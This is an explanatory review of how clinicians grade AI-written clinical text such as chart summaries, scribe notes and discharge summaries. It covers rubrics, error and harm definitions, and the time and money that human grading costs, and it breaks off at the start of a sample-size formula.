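# How clinicians grade AI-written clinical text, what it costs, how far they agree, and what can replace them

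## AI-written clinical text and how it is checked

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text and writes new text in response to an instruction. Hospitals and their software suppliers use these models to write parts of the medical record, such as summaries of a patient's history, visit notes and discharge summaries. Patients and clinicians also ask them medical questions. The text usually reads well, but some of it is wrong, and a clinician who relies on a wrong statement may treat the patient incorrectly. Clinicians therefore grade samples of a model's writing, usually before a hospital begins using the model routinely and sometimes afterwards.

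A rater is a person who grades the AI text, here usually a doctor or nurse. The rater uses a rubric, a written list of criteria and scoring rules, and compares the text with the source record, meaning the chart, transcript or notes from which the model produced it. Some studies also have a reference text, a version of the same document written by a person. Adjudication here means the whole procedure by which people grade a text and settle their differences.

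### The documents

Chart summaries exist because medical records have become too long to read. According to *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, one in five patients admitted to hospital arrives with a record about as long as *Moby Dick*, or some 206,000 words. A summary condenses selected notes for a clinician who is about to see the patient. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians in San Diego tried such a tool, which ran on the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. In one case, the summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, as moderate when the cardiology note had recorded it as severe.

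An AI scribe, or "ambient" system, transcribes the conversation between patient and clinician and drafts a structured visit note from it, so part of the source record is audio. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a doctor graded each note while listening to the recording, taking notes and consulting the transcript.

A discharge summary describes a patient's hospital stay for the next doctor. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a study at the University of California, San Francisco, a large language model received the notes from a stay of three to six days and wrote the narrative part of the summary, which a physician would otherwise write from the same notes.

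Replies to patients' messages go to readers without medical training, so tone matters as well as content. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Ayers and colleagues that compared ChatGPT's and physicians' replies to questions on a public Reddit forum. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) deals with replies to patients' questions about their own hospital stays.

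Answers to clinical questions are the most loosely defined category. Tam and colleagues cite a study by Maillard and colleagues that compared ChatGPT's advice on bloodstream infections with the plans of infectious disease consultants. But most questions in the studies Tam and colleagues reviewed, such as why someone might have sudden blurred vision, concerned no particular patient. Raters have no chart to check those answers against, so they rely on guidelines and their own knowledge.

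### Why an exam score does not settle their quality

Developers first tested medical models with exam questions. MedQA, an early and widely used benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing examination. Each question has one correct option, so a program can grade thousands of answers quickly. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) treats such scores as an early signal. The questions test recall of facts more than usefulness in practice, and they often cover only a single moment, whereas clinical work proceeds in steps.

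Free text has no answer key, because differently worded summaries can all be correct. Liao and Chen, in *AI Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin, give the example of a patient with an acute kidney injury. Creatinine, a blood marker that rises when the kidneys fail, peaked at 2.1 and fell to 1.3 by discharge. A summary can correctly say that the patient had a kidney injury that improved before discharge, or it can give both creatinine figures. A summary saying that creatinine rose to 2.1 at discharge would be false, even though it repeats more of the record's words and numbers than the first summary.

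Which correct version is best depends on the reader and the task. In *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026) point out that a summary of a radiology report has to keep the site and size of each finding, while a discharge summary in oncology needs the tumour stage, the operation and the chemotherapy. A rater who doesn't know a summary's purpose cannot tell whether an omission is harmful or sensible.

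An exam also gives every question the same weight. A discharge summary that gets nineteen of twenty facts right would score 95%, but if the twentieth is a drug dose ten times too high, the summary is dangerous. The single word "moderate" in the San Diego summary is an error of this sort. Others are harder to spot. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary of a simulated record correctly reported an increase in diabetes medication but attributed it to worsening control of the disease. A rater who went back to the full record found that the clinician had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one, and that the repeat blood test had not yet taken place. Nobody could have known from the summary alone that the reason was invented.

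### The steps of an adjudication

The San Francisco discharge study shows the usual sequence, and with more care than most.

The investigators started from 145,501 hospital stays, of which 6,189 met their criteria, and drew 100 at random for grading. They drew another 100 for refining the model's instructions and training the raters. They limited stays to three to six days, partly to reduce the work for raters, who had to read every note. This also excluded the long and complicated stays, where a summary is hardest to write and most needed. McKinney and colleagues recommend taking consecutive cases where possible, so that the sample includes unclear presentations as well as textbook ones, and calculating beforehand how many cases the study needs to detect a clinically important difference. The physicians who validated the PDSQI-9, a nine-item rubric for AI summaries that Liao and Chen present,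 did this calculation and found that each rater had to grade at least 84 summaries for an 80% chance of detecting the effect they were looking for.

Raters are then trained. In the San Francisco study, they practised classifying errors on two cases from the development set, and eight met the protocol's criteria for retraining. That is a high number for attending physicians reading familiar documents, and it suggests that applying a rubric is a separate skill from knowing medicine.

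The raters then graded independently. For each stay, two hospitalists, physicians who work only with inpatients, read the notes and then two narratives, one by the model and one by a physician, without knowing which was which. This concealment, called blinding, keeps a rater's opinion of AI from affecting the grade. The hospitalists marked errors in both narratives and judged how much harm each error could do. Eight more physicians, from primary care and skilled nursing facilities, joined them in rating overall quality, because doctors like these receive discharge summaries and have to act on them.

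The investigators graded both narratives against the notes. Had they used the physician's summary as the standard, its mistakes would have counted as correct, and a relevant fact that only the model had picked up would have looked like an error. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, a blinded comparison from 2026, points out a weakness in grading against the source record. The treating physicians had seen and talked to their patients, but the raters had only the written notes, so something true that a physician learned at the bedside and never recorded in the notes can be mistaken for an invention.

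Raters who work separately will disagree, so each study needs a way to handle the differences. In the San Francisco study, a third physician merged the two raters' error lists for each narrative, averaging the harm scores when both had reported the same error and keeping errors that only one had reported. Keeping only the errors that both reported would have produced shorter lists from the same grading, so two studies can report different error rates solely because they settled disagreements differently. Other teams have the raters discuss each case until they agree, take a majority vote, or leave the differences unresolved. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* used no consensus round and states that some disagreement would be expected even after one, because clinical judgments differ.

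The last step is to report the review, and Khoruzhaya and colleagues drew up a checklist for this. They want at least two independent experts for each review, and a published account of the blinding, the raters' agreement and how they resolved disputes. They also ask for the mean, spread and confidence interval of each criterion and a justification of the sample size. They drew up the checklist because 211 of the 216 publications they examined cited no reporting standard.

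### Three grading formats

A rater can score one text, choose between two, or pass or fail a text.

Scoring means judging a text by itself, criterion by criterion, usually on a Likert scale, which is a set of ordered grades such as 1 for poor to 5 for excellent. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that these scales mostly have between three and nine levels, and that raters disagree more when there are more levels. The score may also be a count of errors, or the amount of editing the text needs before it is acceptable. Scores are convenient because a hospital can average them and track them from month to month. However, they depend on raters sharing an idea of what a 4 means, and a strict rater and a lenient one may give different scores even when they have the same opinion of the text.

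In the second format, the rater sees two versions side by side and picks the better one or declares a tie. Liao and Chen describe such choices as often more stable than scores, which is plausible because raters don't have to decide what a score of 4 means. But a preference is only relative, so if both summaries are unsafe, one can still be chosen as the better one. The San Francisco raters both scored the narratives and chose between them, which avoids this problem but takes more work.

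Graders can pass or fail a whole document or each item in a rubric. According to Croxford and colleagues, this format breaks a complicated assessment into simpler and perhaps more objective decisions, but it penalizes small errors more heavily because there is no grade between acceptable and unacceptable. It also discards detail. In San Diego, the software vendor required physicians to mark each summary as positive or negative, and Kahl and colleagues found that some summaries marked positive had drawn criticism in the free-text comments. Pass or fail suits the decision whether a document may go into the chart as it stands, but a developer who wants to know what to repair needs more detail.

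### Usual practice, then and now

The review by Tam and colleagues is the fullest account of how researchers did such grading in the early years. They searched PubMed, the main index of medical research, for work published between January 2018 and February 2024, and analysed 142 studies in which people graded a language model's output on a health topic.

Most of the studies had 20 raters or fewer and 100 texts or fewer. The median number of raters was lowest for clinical decision support (advice on diagnosis and treatment), at two, and was between three and five for most other uses. The risks would suggest using more raters for clinical decision support, but Tam and colleagues suspect that qualified raters for this work are harder to find and more expensive. Only 41 studies (29%) stated that raters were blinded; 20 stated that they were not, and 80 gave no information. Few printed the instructions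 given to raters, so the amount of training is mostly unknown. The review reports the numbers of texts graded but not how many teams calculated in advance the number they needed.

Tam and colleagues used this material to build a framework called QUEST, after the initials of its five principles: quality, understanding, expression, safety and trust. The principles are divided into 17 narrower dimensions, such as accuracy and empathy. Under the framework, a team plans the evaluation, trains its raters, has them grade a first batch and measures their agreement. If agreement is too low, the team revises the guidelines, retrains the raters and repeats the test. Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 texts and six raters for clinical uses, and 100 texts and four raters for education. They took these sample sizes from the 75th percentile of the studies in their review. The sizes therefore reflect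 what the larger early studies did, and a team that adopts them still does not know whether 130 texts are enough for its own question.

Practice changed slowly after that. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies published up to July 2025, 33 of them from 2025. Panels generally had five members or fewer, and in 22 studies one or two people did all the grading. Five-point scales and rubrics written by the researchers themselves were still common. Even in the 2026 emergency department comparison, a single reviewer graded each case.

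Advice on evaluation has changed more than practice has. McKinney and colleagues, who revised their primer in October 2026, recommend that teams set their hypotheses and endpoints before they start and use an established instrument such as QUEST instead of their own rubric, so that others can pool the results. They note that many journals now require a reporting checklist. They still consider clinician review the gold standard, but concede that it is hard to scale up and that raters may never reach consensus.

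Those two weaknesses are the main argument for having programs do the grading. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) makes this argument for visit notes, where manual review varies between raters and cannot cover every note that a system in daily use produces. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* suggests that automated grading could be cheap, consistent and almost immediate. The proposed substitutes range from formulas that compare a text's wording with that of a reference text to a second language model that applies the rubric instead of a clinician.

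## What clinicians are asked to judge: accuracy, omissions and harm

A program can replace a rater only if it reaches the same verdict, which depends on the rubric's definitions. Most rubrics cover whether the statements in the AI text are correct, whether anything important is missing, and whether a mistake could injure someone. Research teams define these things differently, and the definitions alone can greatly change a result. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. According to *CuraView* (2026), which describes a system for detecting hallucinations in medical text, such rates are not directly comparable between tasks, or between studies that grade single sentences and those that grade whole documents.

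### Inaccuracy, hallucination and omission

A hallucination is a statement in the AI text that the source record does not support. An omission is clinically relevant information in the source record that the AI text leaves out. To find hallucinations, the rater checks each statement in the summary against the record. Finding omissions requires going through the record and deciding whether each fact missing from the summary was relevant enough to include, since a good summary leaves out most of the record.

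Inaccuracy is the least settled term. In the narrow sense, it means a statement that the record contradicts. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) classed an error as an inaccuracy if the correct value was somewhere in the original note, and as a hallucination if it wasn't. One summary reported a HINTS exam, a bedside test of eye movements in dizzy patients, as positive when the note had it as negative, which was an inaccuracy. Another mentioned follow-up with rheumatology and neurology that appeared nowhere in the note, which was a hallucination.

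Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, count both kinds as hallucinations. They worked for Tortus AI, a London company that makes an AI scribe, and they divide hallucinations into four types:

- Fabrication is information with no evidence in the text.
- Negation is a statement that denies a clinically relevant fact.
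- Causality is a guess at the cause of a condition without explicit support.
- Contextual errors mix up topics that have nothing to do with each other.

A model that often turned "no chest pain" into "chest pain" would therefore have a high inaccuracy rate in San Francisco and a high hallucination rate in London.

### Unsupported statements and false ones

Whether the record supports a statement is a separate question from whether the statement is true. The two answers are usually the same, but cases where they differ test how well a rubric separates the questions.

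Some statements are clinically sound but absent from the record. In the emergency study, GPT-4 added advice on when to come back to hospital and described follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions often suited the patient's diagnosis, but they counted them as hallucinations under their protocol. This strictness is justified because a discharge summary is also a record of what happened, and a doctor who reads a warning about chest pain in it will assume that someone gave the patient that warning.

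Inferences are harder to judge. In *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, the scribe company Abridge publishes its own grading rules and gives the example of a conversation about continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a blood test of average sugar levels. The note then mentions diabetes, although nobody used the word. Abridge's raters would call this a reasonable inference because most clinicians would feel confident making it, though it isn't quite certain, since doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome. Abridge has five levels of support: directly supported, reasonable inference, questionable inference, unmentioned and contradicted. With only two levels, a rater would have to group the diabetes statement with either the verbatim facts or the inventions.

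Some rubrics even reward inference. The PDSQI-9, given in full in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), has an item on drawing separate facts together. In the rubric's example, a patient has an HbA1c of 9.2%, has a prescription for metformin and reports not following dietary recommendations. A model that synthesizes well might write that the diabetes is poorly controlled because the patient has not kept to the treatment and the lifestyle advice. But the patient did not report skipping the metformin, and the notes do not record what caused the high reading. A rater who applied the Tortus definitions literally could mark this answer as a causality hallucination.

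A model can also copy a mistake that is already in the chart. For example, a note might put a kidney stone on the left when the scan showed it on the right, and the summary might repeat "left". Under the PDSQI-9, this is neither a fabrication nor a falsification, even if the original statement is clinically implausible. A Tortus rater would also accept it, because it is in the source. The San Francisco definition of an inaccuracy includes information that is "not factual", which might cover a copied mistake, but those raters had only the one note and would rarely have known it was wrong. Accepting copied mistakes is a reasonable way to grade the model, which summarized what it was given, but it doesn't help the patient, and a hospital that grades summaries only against the chart will not find these errors.

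Omissions are hard to judge because a fact's relevance depends on the reader. If a patient has used the same dose of a cholesterol drug for years, a surgeon setting a broken wrist doesn't need to know, but a family doctor updating the medication list after a hospital stay may read the drug's absence as a decision to stop it. The PDSQI-9 therefore has two grades of omission. A pertinent omission could directly affect the intended reader's decisions, while a potentially pertinent one would be useful to know but requires no action from that reader. For a family doctor, leaving out a consultant's recommendation to arrange a bone density scan is pertinent, while leaving out that the consultant has already ordered the scan is only potentially pertinent. Williams and colleagues left relevance to each reviewer's judgment, and their list of omissions includes a urine test positive for cocaine that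 the reviewer described as "not extremely relevant".

### Severity and likelihood of harm

When clinicians rate harm, they judge how severe and how likely injury would be if someone acted on the text. Errors that could cause more severe injury are often less likely to cause it. A prescription for a thousand times the usual dose could kill, but a pharmacist would almost certainly stop it. A prescription for twice the usual dose is less dangerous but much more likely to reach the patient.

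Likelihood can also mean either how often a model makes a certain error or how often that error, once it is in the text, leads to injury. A hospital can estimate the first by counting errors in a sample. Raters can only guess at the second, because it depends on whether a reader notices the mistake, whether they act on it, and whether there is another safeguard, such as an allergy alert in the pharmacy system.

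Many scales blur these distinctions. Abridge helpfully grades severity separately from support, but its top severity grade covers both errors that would most likely have some negative impact on care and errors with a non-trivial chance of causing substantial harm. A likely minor harm and a less likely but serious one can therefore get the same grade. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), annotators mark a passage, then choose the type of hallucination from one menu and the risk level, from no risk to catastrophic, from another. With separate menus, they can record when an obvious fabrication is harmless or a small distortion is dangerous.

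### Scoring the whole document

One established way to grade a document is to read all of it and score it on several qualities. In *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)*, Stetson, Bakken and colleagues (2012) tested such a scale on admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries, with 31 physicians as raters. The PDQI-9 has nine attributes: accurate, thorough, up-to-date, consistent, useful, succinct, organized, synthesized and comprehensible. Raters read a short description of an ideal note for each attribute and score the note from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), so totals run from 9 to 45.

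Researchers later applied the scale to AI text. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, a member of the study team used it to score three versions of ChatGPT's note for each of 14 cases. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, blinded clinicians compared an AI scribe's notes with physicians' notes, using criteria taken largely from the scale.

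The PDQI-9's descriptions of its nine attributes leave a lot to the rater. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* quotes the definition of an accurate note as one that is true and free of incorrect information. That study, which graded notes at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, dropped two of the nine attributes. The researchers could not judge whether a note was up to date without the patient's other recent notes, and they found "extremely relevant", part of the description of a useful note, too ambiguous to apply. The PDQI-9 also has no separate item for invented content, because Stetson and colleagues were grading notes written by physicians.

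The PDSQI-9 is an adaptation for AI summaries that each cover several notes. Nine people developed it: three physicians who were also informatics specialists, two software developers, two data scientists, a computer scientist and a quality improvement specialist. They came from universities, a health system and Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records. They used a "semi-Delphi" process, in which experts revise a draft over several rounds until they agree.

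In the first round, the rubric's developers reviewed the literature, chose the PDQI-9 as their starting point and listed the ways language models tend to fail. They removed "up-to-date" and "consistent", which they thought other attributes could cover, and added one item on citations and one on stigmatizing language. In the second round, they refined the definitions and wrote detailed scoring instructions. In the third, three senior physicians from different specialties tried the rubric, and the group changed it until all three agreed on the wording.

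| Attribute | What the rater judges | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | Links from statements to source notes | No citations, or several wrong ones | Every statement correctly cited, ordered by relevance |
| Accurate | Truth and faithfulness to the notes | Several major fabrications or falsifications | Every statement traceable to the notes |
| Thorough | Coverage of the patient's issues | More than one pertinent omission | No pertinent or potentially pertinent omission |
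| Useful | Relevance to the intended reader | Nothing pertinent | Only pertinent statements, in suitable detail |
| Organized | Order and grouping | Disordered and incoherent | Logical in both order and grouping |
| Comprehensible | Clarity of language | Complex, inconsistent, unfamiliar wording | Plain, familiar wording |
| Succinct | Economy of language | Wordy and repetitive throughout | Fewest possible words |
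| Synthesized | Reasoning that connects the facts | Incorrect reasoning or grouping | A full clinical overview with priorities |
| Stigmatizing | Language that blames or discredits the patient | Yes or no only | Yes or no only |

Raters skip the synthesis item if the notes contain nothing to synthesize. Each intermediate score also has its own description, which is much more specific than a range from "not at all" to "extremely". For accuracy, a 4 means a statement is slightly out of line with its source or timing but still factually right about diagnosis and treatment. A 3 means a statement comes from the notes but appears in the wrong context, and a 2 means there is one major error with an overt falsification or fabrication.

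The definition of "accurate" still mixes truth with traceability. The short definition requires a summary to be true, but a score of 5 requires only that raters can trace every statement back to the notes. Errors copied from the chart are exempt, so the score ultimately measures traceability. There is no item for harm, and a single major falsification lowers the accuracy score to 2 regardless of how seriously it would harm the patient.

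To test the rubric on summaries of varied quality, the Wisconsin team had GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3-8B summarize three to five notes for each of 200 patients, with some instructions deliberately calling for invented or missing facts. Seven physicians graded the summaries. Their scores clearly separated the best from the worst, but this was an easy test, since the best came from the strongest model with clean instructions and the worst from weaker models told to make mistakes. The results don't show how well the rubric separates two good models.

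In a factor analysis, which looks for scores that rise and fall together, the scores for cited, useful, organized and succinct largely moved as a group. Accuracy and comprehensibility each moved almost entirely on their own. Good organization was therefore little evidence that a summary was accurate, which is a strong reason not to add the scores into a total. Williams and colleagues mention an evaluation of an AI scribe in which 35 notes averaged 48 points out of 50 on a modified PDQI, but the evaluators did not report how many errors the notes contained.

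### Counting errors sentence by sentence

Asgari and colleagues counted errors directly. They took 25 transcripts from PriMock, a public set of mock primary care consultations, and ran 18 experiments with different instructions and processing steps. Each experiment produced 25 notes, which gave them 450 pairs of transcript and note to check.

Fifty doctors graded the notes on a platform called CREOLA, after completing a short course and passing a questionnaire. Two doctors reviewed each transcript and its note. They checked each sentence of the note and marked it as a hallucination if the transcript contained no evidence for it. Then they went through the transcript and marked each clinically relevant sentence missing from the note as an omission. To speed this up, the platform highlighted the closest matching sentences in the other document. An error was major if it could change the patient's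 diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

Hallucinations appeared in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%), and 84 of those 191 sentences (44%) had major ones. The notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions (16.7%) were major. Fabrications were the most common type of hallucination at 43%, followed by negations at 30%. Major hallucinations occurred most often in the plan, the part of the note that contains instructions for colleagues and patients.

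The hallucination rate of 1.47% sounds very low partly because it is a share of sentences, not notes. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so there were about 0.42 hallucinated sentences per note, and at most about 42% of notes contained one. The omission rate has an even larger denominator, the roughly 110 sentences in a transcript, which include greetings, repetitions and small talk that no note should contain. The doctors found an average of 3.8 omitted sentences per note, of which 0.64 were major.

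The pooled rates don't describe any one system either. In one experiment, the model first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them. Those 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. The pooled figures also appear to include an experiment that used notes written by clinicians. The better configurations did far better than the average. One produced one major hallucination and 10 major omissions in 25 notes, and another produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions.

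Asgari and colleagues conclude that careful instructions can bring errors below human rates. They compare their results with an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per clinician-written note. However, their headline figures for the best configurations include only major errors, while the earlier figures were for errors in general. When minor omissions are included, the first of those configurations left out 3.4 sentences per note, only slightly below the earlier study's four omissions. All the investigators were employees of the company, and two of them scored the clinical impact of the errors.

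To grade harm, the team adapted a method from medical device regulation. Each error gets one of five consequence levels, from minor to catastrophic, and one of five likelihood levels, and a grid converts the pair into a risk score from 1 to 5. Likelihood means how often the error appears in the output, not how often it would injure a patient. *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs*, the 2024 preprint of the same study by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, gives the scores in the grid. An error that could kill one patient has a "major" consequence and scores 2 if it is very rare, while an error that only causes inconvenience but appears in almost every note scores 3.

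That ordering may suit a manufacturer deciding what to repair first, but a clinician would hardly consider the inconvenience the more dangerous error. The sample of 25 notes is also too small for the lowest likelihood level, which is for errors in fewer than 1% of notes, because a single error already gives a rate of 4%.

### Error types with a harm score

Williams and colleagues combined error types with a severity scale. They drew 100 visits at random from 202,059 eligible visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, between 2012 and 2023. They had GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo each summarize the emergency physician's note, typically about 800 words long, and instructed both models not to add anything that wasn't in it.

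Two emergency medicine residents independently checked each summary for inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions in ten areas, such as allergies, examination findings and the plan. They settled differences by discussion, and an attending physician decided if necessary. Among GPT-4's summaries, 10% contained at least one inaccuracy, 42% at least one hallucination and 47% at least one omission, while 33% had no errors. The figures for GPT-3.5-turbo were 36%, 64% and 50%, with 10% free of errors.

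The hallucination figure depends heavily on the setting. In the most common type, with 15 cases, GPT-4 inserted plausible text where the university had redacted the note to protect the patient's identity. A model working inside the hospital would see the unredacted note. Most of the other hallucinations were added instructions about follow-up or returning. When Williams and colleagues excluded both types, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%.

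After the main analysis, one attending physician scored the potential harm of every GPT-4 error on a scale adapted from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, where 0 means no potential for harm, 3 temporary harm, 4 permanent harm and 7 death. The mean was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or more. Two of these were omissions. One summary left out that staff had activated the emergency stroke protocol, and another left out an eye pressure measurement. The worst error, which scored 6, was a hallucination in which GPT-4 wrote that the patient had vertigo, likely due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. This error was one of the filled gaps, so the adjustment that improves GPT-4's results also excludes it.

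The mean of 0.57 is an average per error, not per summary. Most of the 122 errors in the published breakdown had little or no potential for harm, so the average is a poor guide to the few with more. The scale measures only severity, so an error that could conceivably kill scores 7 however unlikely that is, unless the physician lowers the score to reflect the low likelihood. Readers can't tell from the score whether that happened. Points 4 and 5 also overlap, since both cover lifelong bodily or psychological injury.

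The two studies differ on which errors are worse. In the Tortus study, hallucinations were far more likely than omissions to be major. In San Francisco, hallucinations had the lowest mean harm score (0.42), below omissions (0.67) and inaccuracies (0.70). Much of this difference probably comes from how the teams defined hallucination. The San Francisco team put contradictions in a separate category and counted sensible return advice as hallucination, which left the hallucination category with many harmless items. The Tortus team counted contradictions as hallucinations and considered them the most concerning type.

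Both teams tested June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which are now very old. TORTUS expects later models to make fewer errors than it reported. The reported error rates are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but the grading methods do not depend on the model.

### One summary under three schemes

A short invented case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose an emergency physician's note contains five sentences:

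1. A 68-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, came in with palpitations.
2. She has taken the same dose of levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid for six years.
3. Penicillin once made her face swell.
4. Her heart rate fell from 130 to 85 beats a minute after intravenous metoprolol.
5. She went home on metoprolol tablets, 25 mg twice a day, and will see her cardiologist within a week.

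A model summarizes the note for her family doctor:

1. A 68-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation came in with palpitations.
2. Her heart rate settled after intravenous metoprolol.
3. She went home on metoprolol tablets, 50 mg twice a day.
4. She will see her cardiologist within a week.
5. She should return at once if she faints or has chest pain.

The summary doubles the dose, adds advice that isn't in the note, and leaves out the allergy and the thyroid drug. The harm scores in the last column are one plausible set.

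| Flaw | PDSQI-9 | Tortus count | San Francisco scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose of 50 mg instead of 25 mg | Falsification; accuracy falls to 2 | Major hallucination | Inaccuracy, harm 3 |
| Added return advice | Not in the notes, but no major error | Minor hallucination | Hallucination, harm 0 |
| Missing penicillin allergy | Pertinent omission | Major omission | Omission, harm 7 |
| Missing levothyroxine | Potentially pertinent omission | Minor omission | Omission, harm 2 |

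On the PDSQI-9, the summary could earn 5 for organization, comprehensibility and succinctness and 4 for usefulness. It gets 2 for accuracy and 1 for citations, because it has none. Thoroughness is harder to score. A 3 means one pertinent omission, and a 2 means one pertinent omission plus several potentially pertinent ones, but this summary has one of each. If the rater chooses 2 and the hospital ignores the factor analysis and averages the seven scores, the result is 3.4 out of 5. That is a mediocre score for a summary that would lead the patient to take twice her dose and might lead her doctor to prescribe penicillin.

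Under the Tortus rules, two of the summary's five sentences count as hallucinations and two of the note's five sentences count as omissions, so both rates are 40%. One of the hallucinations and one of the omissions are major. Under the San Francisco rules, the summary would fail on all three error types, with a mean harm score of 3.0.

Raters could reasonably dispute some of these entries. Too much thyroid hormone can trigger atrial fibrillation, so a cardiologist might call the missing levothyroxine a major omission, which would lower the PDSQI-9 thoroughness score to 1. A rater who thinks of the worst outcome would score the allergy 7, but one who expects the pharmacy to catch the mistake from its records might score it 3, which would lower the mean to 2.0.

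Now suppose the model had added three more harmless but unsupported instructions, such as to rest and drink enough water. The danger to the patient would not change, but the Tortus hallucination rate would rise from 40% to 63%, because five of eight sentences would lack support. The mean harm score would fall from 3.0 to 1.7, because the average would include three more zeros. The PDSQI-9 accuracy score would probably stay at 2.

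## What human grading costs

Whichever scheme a team chooses, the main cost is clinicians' time, and most of the work starts again when the developer changes the model.

### Where the time goes

In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, physicians recorded how long they took to grade each summary, including reading time. The median was 10.93 minutes for junior physicians and 9.82 for senior ones. The source notes had a median of 2,971 words, and the summaries had about 330. Even if scoring took no time, the junior physicians were reading about 300 words a minute, which is fast for someone looking for errors. At that speed, a physician would need more than eleven hours to read a record as long as *Moby Dick*.

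Reading probably accounts for most of the ten minutes. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds just to read a simulated general practice record. Looking up particular facts is also slow. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, eight physicians took an average of 10.3 minutes per patient to answer 19 questions about heart failure from the chart. Giving them a model's summary along with the chart saved less than a minute, a difference that could be due to chance.

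Grading is slow even when there is no record to read. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians graded answers to patients' questions. Most answers were shorter than eight sentences. Judging a whole answer took 239 seconds on average, and judging six of its sentences one by one took 460.

Each additional rater has to do the reading again as well as the grading. At the junior physicians' pace, the 779 evaluations in the PDSQI-9 study come to about 140 hours. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,356 physician annotations on triage cases, about three for each of 2,454 scenarios. Many scenarios were the same case with the patient's gender or tone changed, but no physician saw two versions of one case. This kept the judgments independent, but it also prevented physicians from saving time by reusing an earlier reading.

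Training the raters adds less time. The seven PDSQI-9 raters attended a live session and then graded three practice cases each, which would have taken them nearly four hours in total. Settling disagreements can take longer, and it sometimes fails. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared models' and clinicians' answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. Two evaluators graded the answers separately and then discussed every score on which they differed by more than one point out of five. They could not agree on 18 of the 524 items, so the team dropped those items even though they had already been graded.

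Comparing several models multiplies the amount graders must read. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, estimate that one model's answers to 40 cases on blood vessel procedures fill 400 to 500 pages. Four models would produce 1,600 to 2,000 pages, and grading them would require expertise in peripheral vascular surgery, interventional cardiology and neuroendovascular medicine. This is only an estimate, since they deliberately used no human raters, and it reflects very long answers of ten pages or more per case.

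A new version of a system needs new grades, because a hospital can't judge it from grades of the previous version. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of Hyperscribe, an AI scribe from Canvas Medical, where several of them work. The median score was about 84% for the first four versions and about 95% starting with the fifth, which ran on newer language models.

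### What raters are paid

Hourly pay varies about twentyfold. Bologna and colleagues hired physicians through the freelance platform Upwork at $25 an hour. The recruitment company Mercor's *Medical Expert* listing offers US physicians $130 to $180 an hour to develop and evaluate medical AI. According to *Metric Match* (2026), an oncologist can cost up to $500 an hour. At these rates, a ten-minute grading costs about $4 to $83 per rater.

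The Rwandan team paid its evaluators $9.17 per question-answer pair. The unit is slightly unclear because each question had six answers, but *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by members of the same team, gives the figure as the price per response. General practitioners received $5.43 for each answer they wrote for the study, so on that reading, checking an answer cost more than writing one.

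Rutunda and colleagues also worked out the cost of checking every answer in a national service. If each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question per working day, the checking would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the fee. Checking a sample would be far cheaper and enough to estimate how often the answers are wrong, but it would not stop a particular wrong answer from reaching a patient.

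### How many clean texts a low error rate takes

Samples become expensive when the error in question is rare. Suppose raters grade *n* randomly chosen texts and find no serious error. If the true rate of such errors is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

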